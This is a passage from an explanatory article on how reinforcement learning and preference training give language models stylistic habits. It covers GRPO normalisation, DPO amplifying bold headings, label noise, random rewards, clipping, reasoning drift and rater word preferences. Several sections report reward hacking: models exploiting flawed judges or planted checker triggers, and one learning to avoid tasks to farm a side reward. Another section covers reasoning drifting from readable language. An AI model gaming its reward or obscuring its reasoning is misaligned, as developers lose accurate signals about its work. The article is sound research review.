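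They tested this by training the same Llama model with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on a general test that corrects for length, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on creative writing. GPT-4o judged both. The count of different answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28, far below the original 5.28. In this experiment, then, the division explains some of the lost quality but very little of the lost variety.

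The division made no difference when Li and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong and the reward has no noise. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for short runs training a billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy was 52.6 percent with the division. Two runs of a variant without the division or the adjustment for length reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent. The difference between those two runs is about as large as the improvement.

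*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes training models to recommend items, with each recommendation scored by the share of people who chose it. If one of a model's lists contains an item that only one person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain nothing anyone named, that item earns the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One training run with this method went badly wrong, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another run, on a different model and with a control on length, worked well, so the paper treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

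### When correctness ties, side rewards decide

Developers often add small terms to a correctness reward, for example to discourage long answers or enforce a format. They keep these terms small so that they can't outweigh correctness. But when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, correctness contributes nothing to the spread of their rewards.

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and a heading earns an extra 0.004. In a group of three correct answers and one wrong one, a correct answer with a heading gets an advantage 0.009 higher than the other correct answers. If all four answers are correct and only one has a heading, the difference is 2.31, about 250 times as large.

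Ties also become more common as a model improves. If it solves a problem half the time, eight attempts are all correct or all wrong in fewer than 1 group in 100. If it solves the problem 95 percent of the time, all eight are correct in 66 groups in 100. Side rewards could therefore have the most influence late in training, on problems the model already solves reliably.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *EFRame* that in tied groups a length term can reward a wrong answer for being shorter and penalise a correct one for being longer. For this reason, they used plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible. Correct answers can also be penalised for length in a near tie. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that when 15 of 16 responses are correct, a correct response of above-average length can end up with a negative advantage, because the advantages in a group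 add up to zero.

Making the side term smaller may not help. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) rewards answers that agree with the majority and adds a bonus or penalty of at most 0.05, which is too small to lift a dissenting answer above a majority one. But when all the answers agree, the size of this term cancels out of the advantage, so it produces updates of the normal size.

In the clearest demonstration, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), Yu Wang trained language models to do household tasks in a text simulation rather than to write prose. Completing a task earned 10 points. Predicting the next observation correctly earned a side reward that could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1. In every run that kept both this reward and GRPO's usual division, the model learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, so it predicted almost perfectly but completed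 almost no tasks. Cutting the side reward to a tenth made no difference, but removing only the division brought performance back to the level of a model trained without the side reward.

Wang's setup amplifies small score differences more than ordinary chat training does. It compares up to 200 steps at once, which allows advantages as high as 14, compared with a maximum of about 1.7 among four responses. Most attempts also failed at first, so ties were frequent. In a chat model, differences in content would normally do more to offset a stylistic bonus.

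Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant from 2025, subtracts the group mean but skips the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the step that changes what the algorithm optimises. In the example with four scores, the advantages become -0.001 for three responses and +0.003 for the other, so the update is small too. But if the same feature earns that lead in group after group, the updates add up, and the optimum is again the one in the table for β.

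### One score for every token

Because the score applies to the whole response, standard GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, as *GDEPO* (2026) notes. An opening such as "Certainly!" therefore becomes more likely whenever the advice after it earns the response a high score.

If "Certainly!" appears equally often in good and bad answers, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it, so the changes cancel on average and no tic forms. The changes don't cancel if the reward model gives the opening a small bonus, or if the opening happens to accompany better answers in the batches that the policy generated. The second case is a source of chance separate from the labels, so it can matter even if the reward model is perfect.

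The way an algorithm averages over tokens can also create a habit that no rater asked for. The original version of GRPO divides each response's update by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of -1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 500, each token in the short answer gets a push of -0.01 and each token in the long one only -0.002. Long wrong answers thus get a milder correction per token. Li and colleagues removed this step because it biases training towards longer text. A developer who saw answers growing longer might blame the raters when the cause was the averaging.

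### A controlled test with bold headings

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested how preference training changes a single stylistic feature, the number of sections with bold headings in a model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 such sections before training. They trained some copies of the model by supervised fine-tuning on responses with known numbers of sections, and others by DPO on pairs of these responses in which the preferred one had more sections, fewer, or the same number.

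| Training | Preferred response | Rejected response | Sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 sections | | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 sections | | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 sections | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

The model already wrote more than three sections per response, and no response in the DPO training data had more than three. Fine-tuning on the three-section responses lowered the count, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the headings almost vanished, and when both responses had three sections, the count hardly changed, so DPO alone does not explain the increase.

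The result follows from the DPO loss, which compares the two responses and contains no target for the number of sections. Here the same kind of response also won every pair, so the best-fitting score gap is infinite, and the loss keeps falling for as long as the policy moves toward that kind of response.

Noisy labels would have a less extreme effect. Suppose the response with one more section wins only 55 percent of the time. The best-fitting gap is 0.20, and at β = 0.1 a response with one additional section becomes about 7 times as likely relative to one without it. The shift is limited, but it can still be large. If the policy extends the pattern to longer answers, a response with three additional sections becomes about 400 times as likely. These figures are extrapolations from the formula, since Geng, Ivison and colleagues did not test a weak preference.

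Their experiment shows that DPO can exaggerate a consistent difference far beyond anything in its training data. The researchers built that difference in, so the experiment doesn't show that it has to come from raters' taste or from luck. Their pairs differed in little besides bold headings, which a model can easily produce anywhere, whereas real preference pairs differ in many ways at once. Not every feature responds this way. In Boggia's test, DPO failed to reduce the "not X but Y" contrast.

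### Over-optimization and the noise in simulated raters

Researchers knew before 2023 that with too much training against a reward model, the score keeps rising but people eventually begin to like the answers less. This is called over-optimization, and one early study of it touched directly on label noise.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human raters with language models so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. The first version of its simulated rater was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with human raters 65 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 66 percent of the time, so by the usual measure it was about as good as another person. Yet training on its labels gave qualitatively different results from training on human labels, especially in over-optimization.

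Dubois and colleagues concluded that the simulation was too consistent. They built 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts to imitate disagreement between people, then flipped 25 percent of the labels at random to imitate inconsistency within one person. The revised simulation reproduced the over-optimization that occurred with human labels. They didn't flip labels when they used the simulated raters to evaluate finished models, because uniform noise doesn't change which model ranks higher.

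This result supports the idea that noise makes a reward model easier to exploit. A reward model trained on one consistent judge may match that judge's preferences more closely, which leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit. But the revised simulation differs from the first in both the random flips and the mixture of judges, so its success alone doesn't show how much each contributes to the effect.

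*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) tested the effect of flipped labels by training one reward model on clean preferences and another on the same preferences with 30 percent randomly flipped, then training a policy against each. The policy from the clean labels had a win rate of 74.3 percent, and the other had 48.7 percent. When Wenbin Wu swapped 30 percent of the HH-RLHF labels, the reward models' accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. The experiments used different models and tests, but they suggest that a modest loss of reward-model accuracy can lead to a much worse policy.

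In the same experiment, the policy trained on noisy labels moved further from its starting model, even though random flips shrink score gaps and smaller gaps should mean less movement at a given β. On raw scores, noise should also make an accidental tic grow less. In the toy model with a 90 percent preference for better content, the luckiest of 5,000 words would become roughly 500 times as likely at β = 0.1 with clean labels, but only about 60 times as likely with a quarter of the labels flipped.

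Rescaling could reverse this. If a developer lowers β until the policy favours good content as strongly as it would have with clean labels, the same lucky word becomes tens of thousands of times as likely. Standardising the advantages has a similar effect, because it restores the overall size of the scores but not their accuracy. Mroueh notes that many implementations of PPO, the algorithm that InstructGPT used, also standardise advantages. Whether label noise strengthens tics may therefore depend on how the developer scales the reward, which published accounts of commercial models seldom describe.

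*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) confirms the older pattern with human judges. Answers from a policy trained with PPO improved up to step 79 and were much worse by step 158, although the reward model's score rose throughout. In a separate simulation, 15 percent label noise reduced the true quality reached by every method tested, including the paper's own, which is designed to prevent over-optimization. Neither this paper nor *Two Minds Better Than One* reports counts of words or formats, so the lower quality could have come from tics or from something else.

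Over-optimization doesn't require noisy labels either. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute it to compressing many human aims into one number. Features such as length, politeness and formatting survive the compression because they are easy to detect, and a policy can produce them more easily than better reasoning. A reward model trained on perfectly consistent labels would have the same weakness if its scores relied on those features.

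## What happens when the reward barely depends on content

Label noise weakens the link between a response's content and its score. Several research teams have studied the extreme case by training models on random rewards, which carry no information about the response. Such training still changes a model, and could strengthen its existing habits or give it new ones by chance.

### Two synonyms and a coin

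Suppose a model chooses between two synonyms, "shows" and "demonstrates", and starts with a probability of 50 percent for each. At every step it picks one, and a coin flip gives a reward of +1 or -1. The model stores its preference as a single number, the log-odds of "demonstrates". If p is the current probability of that word and the learning rate is 0.1, the basic form of reinforcement learning changes the log-odds by

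0.1 × reward × (1 - p) after picking "demonstrates"

-0.1 × reward × p after picking "shows"

The reward is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average change is zero. But the first step moves the log-odds up or down by 0.05, and later steps don't cancel it exactly. After 1,000 steps, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.45 across runs. A run one standard deviation from zero gives one word 81 percent and the other 19 percent. About a third of runs end with a more uneven split than that, and about half end with one word at 75 percent or more. Someone who saw only one finished model could easily conclude that the reward favoured the word it uses more.

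Larger batches shrink the drift. If the model makes 100 picks before each step and averages their effects, most of the randomness cancels, and the standard deviation of the log-odds after 1,000 steps falls to 0.16. One word then typically ends at about 54 percent. A KL penalty also limits the drift, because it pulls the log-odds back harder the further they have moved. With one pick per step and β at 0.1, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.8 however long training continues, which typically puts one word at about 69 percent.

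Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that, with two options, random rewards reduce variety on average when the likelier option has a probability below 82.4 percent and increase it above that point. Random rewards therefore tend to make an even choice lopsided, but they don't tend to eliminate the less likely option.

Chance drift also has little effect on rare words. A word that starts at 0.1 percent comes up about once in 1,000 picks, and one pick changes its odds by only about 10 percent. In this toy case, drift can make one of two common phrasings dominate, but it can't make a rare word like "delve" common. A real language model shares its parameters across words and contexts, so an update to one phrase may also change the odds of others.

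### How clipping holds back rare words

The toy case leaves out clipping, a standard part of PPO and GRPO. Both algorithms usually make several updates on each batch of responses. To keep these updates from going too far, clipping sets limits, commonly 0.8 and 1.2, on the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the batch. The algorithm stops pushing a rewarded token up once its ratio passes the upper limit, and stops pushing a penalised token down once its ratio falls below the lower limit.

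These limits are proportional, so they affect rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 1 percent reaches the upper limit at 1.2 percent, while one at 50 percent can rise to 60. A token at 90 percent never reaches the limit, which would be 108 percent. The upper limit therefore cuts off rewards for rare tokens early, which lowers variety, while the lower limit cuts off their penalties early, which raises variety.

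Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this under simplifying assumptions. They split the change in entropy after an update into the effects of the reward, the lower clipping limit and the upper clipping limit. With random rewards, the reward's effect is zero to a first approximation, which leaves only the effects of the two limits. These have opposite signs wherever a single token dominates the model's predictions. The proof covers one update on one sample, for a model with separate parameters for every context, whereas real language models share parameters across contexts.

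The assumption that one token dominates is realistic. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct assigned at least 90 percent probability to one token at 78 percent of the positions that Park and colleagues checked. When they instead trained a model that started with random weights and nearly uniform predictions, random rewards left its entropy roughly constant.

The proof doesn't establish which limit has the larger effect. In experiments with both limits set at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, and random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. A KL penalty did not reverse the result. Park and colleagues also tested the limits with a standard optimiser and real rewards. They copied a model after one update and changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006.

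Chen and colleagues also found that, under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. The rise fits their calculation for two options, because the most likely next token usually already has a probability above 82.4 percent.

With equal limits, then, a reward that ignores content makes a model's already likely outputs even more likely. If the model already opens most answers with "Certainly!", training on this reward should make that opening more common. But entropy is an average over all tokens, so a fall in entropy doesn't show which phrases have become more common or whether any of them are tics.

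### Why random rewards can improve mathematics scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Even rewarding only wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points. Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo models tested, and made some of them worse.

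The closest thing to a stylistic habit in this experiment is code reasoning, Shao and colleagues' term for writing Python to work through a problem without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and in about 90 percent or more after training on random or otherwise uninformative rewards. The habit was useful, because answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it.

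More code can't explain the whole 21.4-point gain, however. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, an increase in code use from 65 to 90 percent would have raised the overall score from 49.4 to 57.6 percent, a gain of about 8 points. Even a model that always used code would have gained only 11.5 points. The rest must come from better accuracy with code, without it, or both.

The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, did not settle on a mechanism. A revision from February 2026 attributes the effect to clipping, which can amplify behaviour that was already likely. Chen and colleagues had argued against that explanation in December 2025. When they trained the same model on random rewards, clipping affected no more than 0.2 percent of tokens. They estimated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Scores often rose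 when they switched clipping off and sometimes fell when they switched it on.

Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. Without clipping, a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, although its training became unstable soon afterwards. They conclude that strong models are more likely to benefit. When most of the responses in a group are correct, a random reward reinforces fewer wrong answers.

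This account explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but it is less good at explaining why those models improve. Chen and colleagues define the damage as the push towards correct answers that is lost when random rewards replace accurate ones. For a group of 16 responses, the average damage is 4 units if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. In both cases, this equals the entire push that accurate rewards would have given, so random rewards give no push towards correct answers on average, however strong the model is.

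Park and colleagues found that entropy fell in all three model families, but in Shao and colleagues' experiments mainly the Qwen models improved. Concentrating on the most likely approach presumably helps only if that approach is good. A useless habit could grow in the same way, because a random reward doesn't distinguish it from a useful one.

Data contamination is another possible explanation. If a model saw the test problems during its original training, further training of almost any kind might bring out the memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of training with unreliable rewards, cites evidence that this happened with MATH-500. Given only the beginning of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model.

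Part of the gain may also be measurement error. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies, including in *Spurious Rewards*. If researchers underestimate a model's performance before training, for instance because of a poor prompt, they will overestimate the improvement.

### The same responses, very different results

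In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to reduce the risk of contamination. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. One came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs per combination. In each pair of runs, the two checkpoints received the same responses with the same random rewards.

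| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best run afterwards | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers that earned a reward by luck, so that number can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that neither contamination nor the mechanics of reinforcement learning fully explains the gains, and that the starting model also matters. In their view, the later checkpoint had abilities it was not yet using reliably.

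Results varied widely across runs and checkpoints. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, the best run gained 66.5 points and the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average, so one run accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain. In a separate experiment, where the model generated fresh responses as it trained, four of eight runs from the same checkpoint reached between 59 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three.

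The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. A checkpoint trained this way on random rewards rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, it never exceeded 23 percent. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably, without gaining new understanding.

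For stylistic tics, the spread of scores is more informative than the best score. Training copies of one model on random rewards produced very different results, as in the toy case. Other things besides accuracy could also have changed during training, but Mao and colleagues did not count words or formats.

### When several answers are equally good

A model can also lose variety when the reward is informative but doesn't distinguish between several good answers. The analysis in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* treats each possible answer as one option with its own adjustable score. Write p for an answer's probability and a for its advantage, here its reward minus the model's current average reward. As training maximises the average reward, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of answers A and B changes at the rate

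p(A) × a(A) - p(B) × a(B)

Because each advantage is multiplied by a probability, the more common of two equally good answers pulls further ahead. Suppose two good verbs have probabilities of 40 and 30 percent and both earn 1 point, while a wrong verb has the remaining 30 percent and earns 0. The average reward is 0.7, so both good verbs have an advantage of 0.3. The formula gives 0.12 - 0.09, or 0.03, so the more common verb's lead grows. By the time the wrong verb has fallen to 1 percent, the good verbs are at about 71 and 28 percent.

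The paper argues that collapse follows even when all the rewards are equal, because sampling noise will always put one answer slightly ahead, but its own formula doesn't support that. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the average drift, which leaves only the chance drift of the toy case. The feedback loop needs at least one worse answer, so that the good ones are better than average.

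*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for GRPO. If the checker that assigns rewards is better than chance, wrong answers die out and the correct answer that was most likely at the start eventually takes over. Checker errors slow this down but don't change which answer wins. If the checker is no better than chance, the probabilities stay the same on average. The analysis leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. With the penalty, answers with equal reward would keep their original probability ratio at the optimum.

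If the same thing happens to phrasing, a model that slightly favours one of two good wordings could end up using it almost every time, even though no rater preferred it. This requires the two wordings to compete directly with something worse. If two openings, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", accompany right answers equally often, neither gains on the other on average, however much training improves the answers.

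### Random errors and errors with a trigger

Most real rewards fall between perfect and random. In the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, the kind of error mattered more than how often it happened. Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, not far below the 75.9 percent it reached with correct rewards. Tolerance varies, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent.

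Errors that a model can learn to trigger do much more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic answers accepted incorrect responses if they contained a certain feature. With correct checking, the model reached 85.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent when the feature was the opening "Certainly", and fell to 0.6 percent when it was the word "python". When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

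The loss of accuracy depended on how much the trigger helped and how often the model used it before training. A consistent error in the reward is therefore most likely to reinforce a habit the model already has, because the model must produce a feature before it can be rewarded for it.

Two other studies in the survey involved AI judges with weaknesses that nobody had planted. One judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning, and the model trained against it wrote "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The judge had the same flaw in every run, so chance must have determined which runs exploited it.

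These results are more relevant to noisy preference labels than the random-reward experiments are. A random reward is drawn independently for each response, so a phrase that happened to score well once is as likely to score badly as well the next time it appears. An accidental bonus in a trained reward model stays the same, so the policy can exploit it like any other consistent error. Training on random rewards shows how far a model can drift without any signal, but it probably understates the effect of a small, constant accidental bonus.

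### Language drift in unrewarded reasoning

Developers often reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, not for the wording of its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied whether that wording drifts from ordinary human language. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) One of their examples, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge.

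Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on school mathematics problems. They trained each model by reinforcement learning and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, with five random seeds for each method. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and had three other small models guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. They averaged the results into one score per method.

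For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from the reinforcement learning runs was harder to follow than reasoning from the fine-tuned runs, by 0.24 and 0.17 on this measure. The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, the two methods differed by only 0.02, in favour of reinforcement learning.

Sullivan and Koller then replaced the outside readers with models from the other four seeds. The Llama models trained by reinforcement learning followed each other's reasoning less well than the fine-tuned Llama models did, and the same was true of Gemma. They conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. The Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning, however, followed each other better than the fine-tuned ones did.

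Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to what Qwen could already do. The base model often gave the right answer but then went on to write another question, so training mostly had to teach it to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few of the problems at first and had to find new ways of working. On this view, models develop new language when a task requires new behaviour.

The evidence that runs drifted in different directions is weaker than the evidence that they became harder to read. If a model's reasoning is muddled, every reader will struggle with it, including models from other seeds. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage, because they all learned from the same written solutions. Much of the reasoning also led to wrong answers, since after reinforcement learning Llama solved only 23 percent of the problems and Gemma 12 percent. Showing that each run has its own idiom would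 require finding words or constructions that recur within a run but not across runs.

Sullivan and Koller also prove three theorems, which depend on defining drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model. This divergence is large when the model gives a low probability to text that people would write. The first theorem is that training on final answers permits unlimited drift. The proof constructs a model that writes the least human-like reasoning possible but still earns full reward because its final answer is correct. The theorem doesn't show that training would ever produce such a model, and other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

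By the second theorem, drift under fine-tuning has a finite limit, because the model has to keep fitting a fixed set of examples. That limit could be very high, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

According to the third theorem, any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. The paper takes this as a sign that developers can't keep a model's reasoning readable without losing some performance. The result relies on an extreme case, in which the best possible model always gives the correct answer. That model assigns zero probability to wrong answers that people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite by the paper's definition, even if every sentence it writes is ordinary English.

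This may matter little in practice. Suppose people answer a question correctly 99 percent of the time and give one particular wrong answer the other 1 percent. A model that gives the wrong answer once in a million times has a drift of only about 0.08, and one that gives it once in a trillion times has a drift of about 0.22. The drift grows without limit as the wrong answer becomes rarer, but very slowly, and none of it involves strange prose. The theorem doesn't establish how much performance a developer would lose by requiring readable language, and Sullivan and Koller did not test it experimentally.

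### Stronger old habits or new ones by chance

This research supports two predictions about tics. If a weak reward strengthens existing habits, repeated runs from the same starting model should all come to overuse the same phrases, and those phrases should already be fairly common before reinforcement learning begins. If it reinforces new habits by chance, repeated runs should end up with different ones.

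The effect of clipping, the feedback loop between equally good answers, and the rise of code reasoning from 65 percent to over 90 all support the first prediction. The prediction would also help explain why models from different companies share some tics. If their base models learned from similar text, they would have similar habits to amplify, even if the companies collected their labels independently. The prediction fits "delve" less well, because the word was rare in ordinary text and neither clipping nor the feedback loop favours rare words. An earlier stage of training would have had to make it common.

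The best evidence for the second prediction is Clark and colleagues' experiment with two equally rewarded wordings, in which the outcome depended on the random seed. The language drift study also supports the prediction, though less clearly.

Both can happen in the same run. Luck may make one of two equally common phrases more frequent, and clipping or the feedback loop may then widen the gap. The result then depends on how often the model uses each phrase at the start. A phrase that appears in about half of answers could become more or less common, while one that already appears in 80 percent would usually become more common.

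Apart from tracking code reasoning and the "Thought Process:" opening, the random-reward and drift studies measure accuracy, entropy or readability, almost always on mathematics or code. Training on random rewards could change a model's score and style independently. For example, it could fill the model's answers with headings without changing its score. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train ten copies of one assistant on random rewards with ordinary user prompts, then count the same list of phrases and formats in each copy's answers before and after training. They would also need to repeat the runs without clipping, because a habit that grows only with clipping comes from the algorithm rather than from luck in the rewards.

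## Shared tastes of raters as a rival explanation

The main rival to the noise explanation is that raters have a real but slight preference for these words and formats. If so, a rater who picks the answer with a formal verb or a bulleted list has not made a mistake, and other raters would tend to pick the same answer.

Raters may share a preference that they would drop if they read carefully. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a blog post about AI writing, argues that models under pressure to perform learn superficial tricks that work on untrained readers. "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum" briefly sounds literary, and raters with many comparisons to finish could each easily reward it.

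### Words that Llama gained after pretraining

Juzek and Ward, whose first study of "delve" had not settled on a cause, looked for such a preference in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B continue from the first half. One was Llama Base, and the other was Llama Instruct, whose later training included DPO. Each version produced over two million words. The table gives some of the largest increases from Base to Instruct, in uses per million words.

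| Word | Llama Base | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. Of 32 words that earlier studies had listed as overused, Instruct used 28 more often than Base did.

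The exact size of each increase means little, because 0.6 uses per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. "Radar" is on the list because a few abstracts were about radar and Instruct, unlike Base, stayed on that subject.

Like the earlier comparison of Llama 2 models, this one can't isolate the effect of preference training, because Meta also fine-tuned the model on example answers and trained it for safety and tool use between Base and Instruct. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because nobody had shown that the other steps cause models to overuse words. But a model can learn "underscore" from example answers as easily as from preference pairs.

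### A narrow preference among new raters

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like these words. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new versions of each. The researchers kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of 21 notorious words such as "delve", because readers had begun to dislike them. They scored each remaining version by adding up the percentage increase from Base to Instruct of every word in it, then dividing the total by 1,000. For 30 abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version (7.2 on average) with a low-scoring one (1.7 on average) of about the same length.

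The researchers used Prolific to recruit 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since developers often hire raters there. Each person compared 20 pairs. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4 percent favoured the version with more of Llama Instruct's words.

That result is statistically significant (p < 0.01) if every rating is independent, but the ratings came from only 213 people and 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It again gives an estimate of 52.4 percent, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The paper reports this estimate as highly significant, but the test compares it with zero instead of 50 percent.

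The word "nuanced" further complicates the result. It adds 8.3 to a version's score by itself, so the pairs that contained it had the largest differences in score. Raters chose the high-scoring version in only 46.6 percent of those pairs, compared with 54.5 percent of the others. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, and they suspect that "nuanced" had become as conspicuous as "delve". If so, raters' taste for particular words can reverse within a year or two, and labels from 2023 might favour words that raters now reject.

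Juzek and Ward excluded 187 people, or 46.8 percent, including 158 who failed attention checks hidden in the text. That rate is in line with other online studies, but it makes the preference among working raters harder to estimate. If the excluded people were clicking at random, including them would have lowered the measured preference from 52.4 percent to about 51.3 percent. But Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the people excluded for rushing may have had the strongest preference.

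The study had no comparison group from other regions, so it can't show whether these raters differ from the users who complain. Juzek and Ward mention age as another possible factor. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may be speeding up an ordinary generational change.

### What so small a preference can do

A 52.4 percent preference barely helps predict any single label. Among 1,000 pairs, raters would choose the version with more favoured words about 524 times. A developer would need about 1,700 such pairs before the preference stood two standard errors above an even split. A rater with this preference would probably not be aware of it.

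Training can still enlarge the 52.4 percent preference. Its log-odds are 0.096, so the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the favoured version over the other by about 2.6 at β = 0.1 and about 120 at β = 0.02. "Underscore" became 29 times as common between Llama Base and Llama Instruct. If this preference were the only cause, β would have to be roughly 0.03. The preference for any one word is presumably smaller, because the 52.4 percent was for whole abstracts that differed in several favoured words.

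However, preferences for related words can support each other. If raters like a formal register, a pair of responses that differ in their use of "underscore" and a pair that differ in their use of "necessitate" both provide evidence of that preference, and a reward model that represents formality can combine them. This would help explain why overused words tend to be formal.

### How little biased data shifts a reward model

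Evidence that raters share tastes in formatting dates from the period when "delve" was at its peak. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in several preference datasets. In the human judgments from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. People also tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an agreeable tone. GPT-4 usually favoured these features more strongly than people did, and also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

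Stronger models may both give better answers and format them more, so these comparisons don't prove that people like the formatting itself. To separate the two, the researchers removed one format at a time from 200 answers. GPT-4 Turbo, rather than people, then compared the original and edited versions. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time and the one with emojis 86.8 percent of the time.

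The researchers then measured how much biased data a reward model needs to develop this preference. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, after deleting those with the format, and added pairs in which the preferred answer differed only in having the format. The table shows how often the trained reward model chose the formatted version of an answer.

| Biased pairs added | Chose bold | Chose list |
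|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

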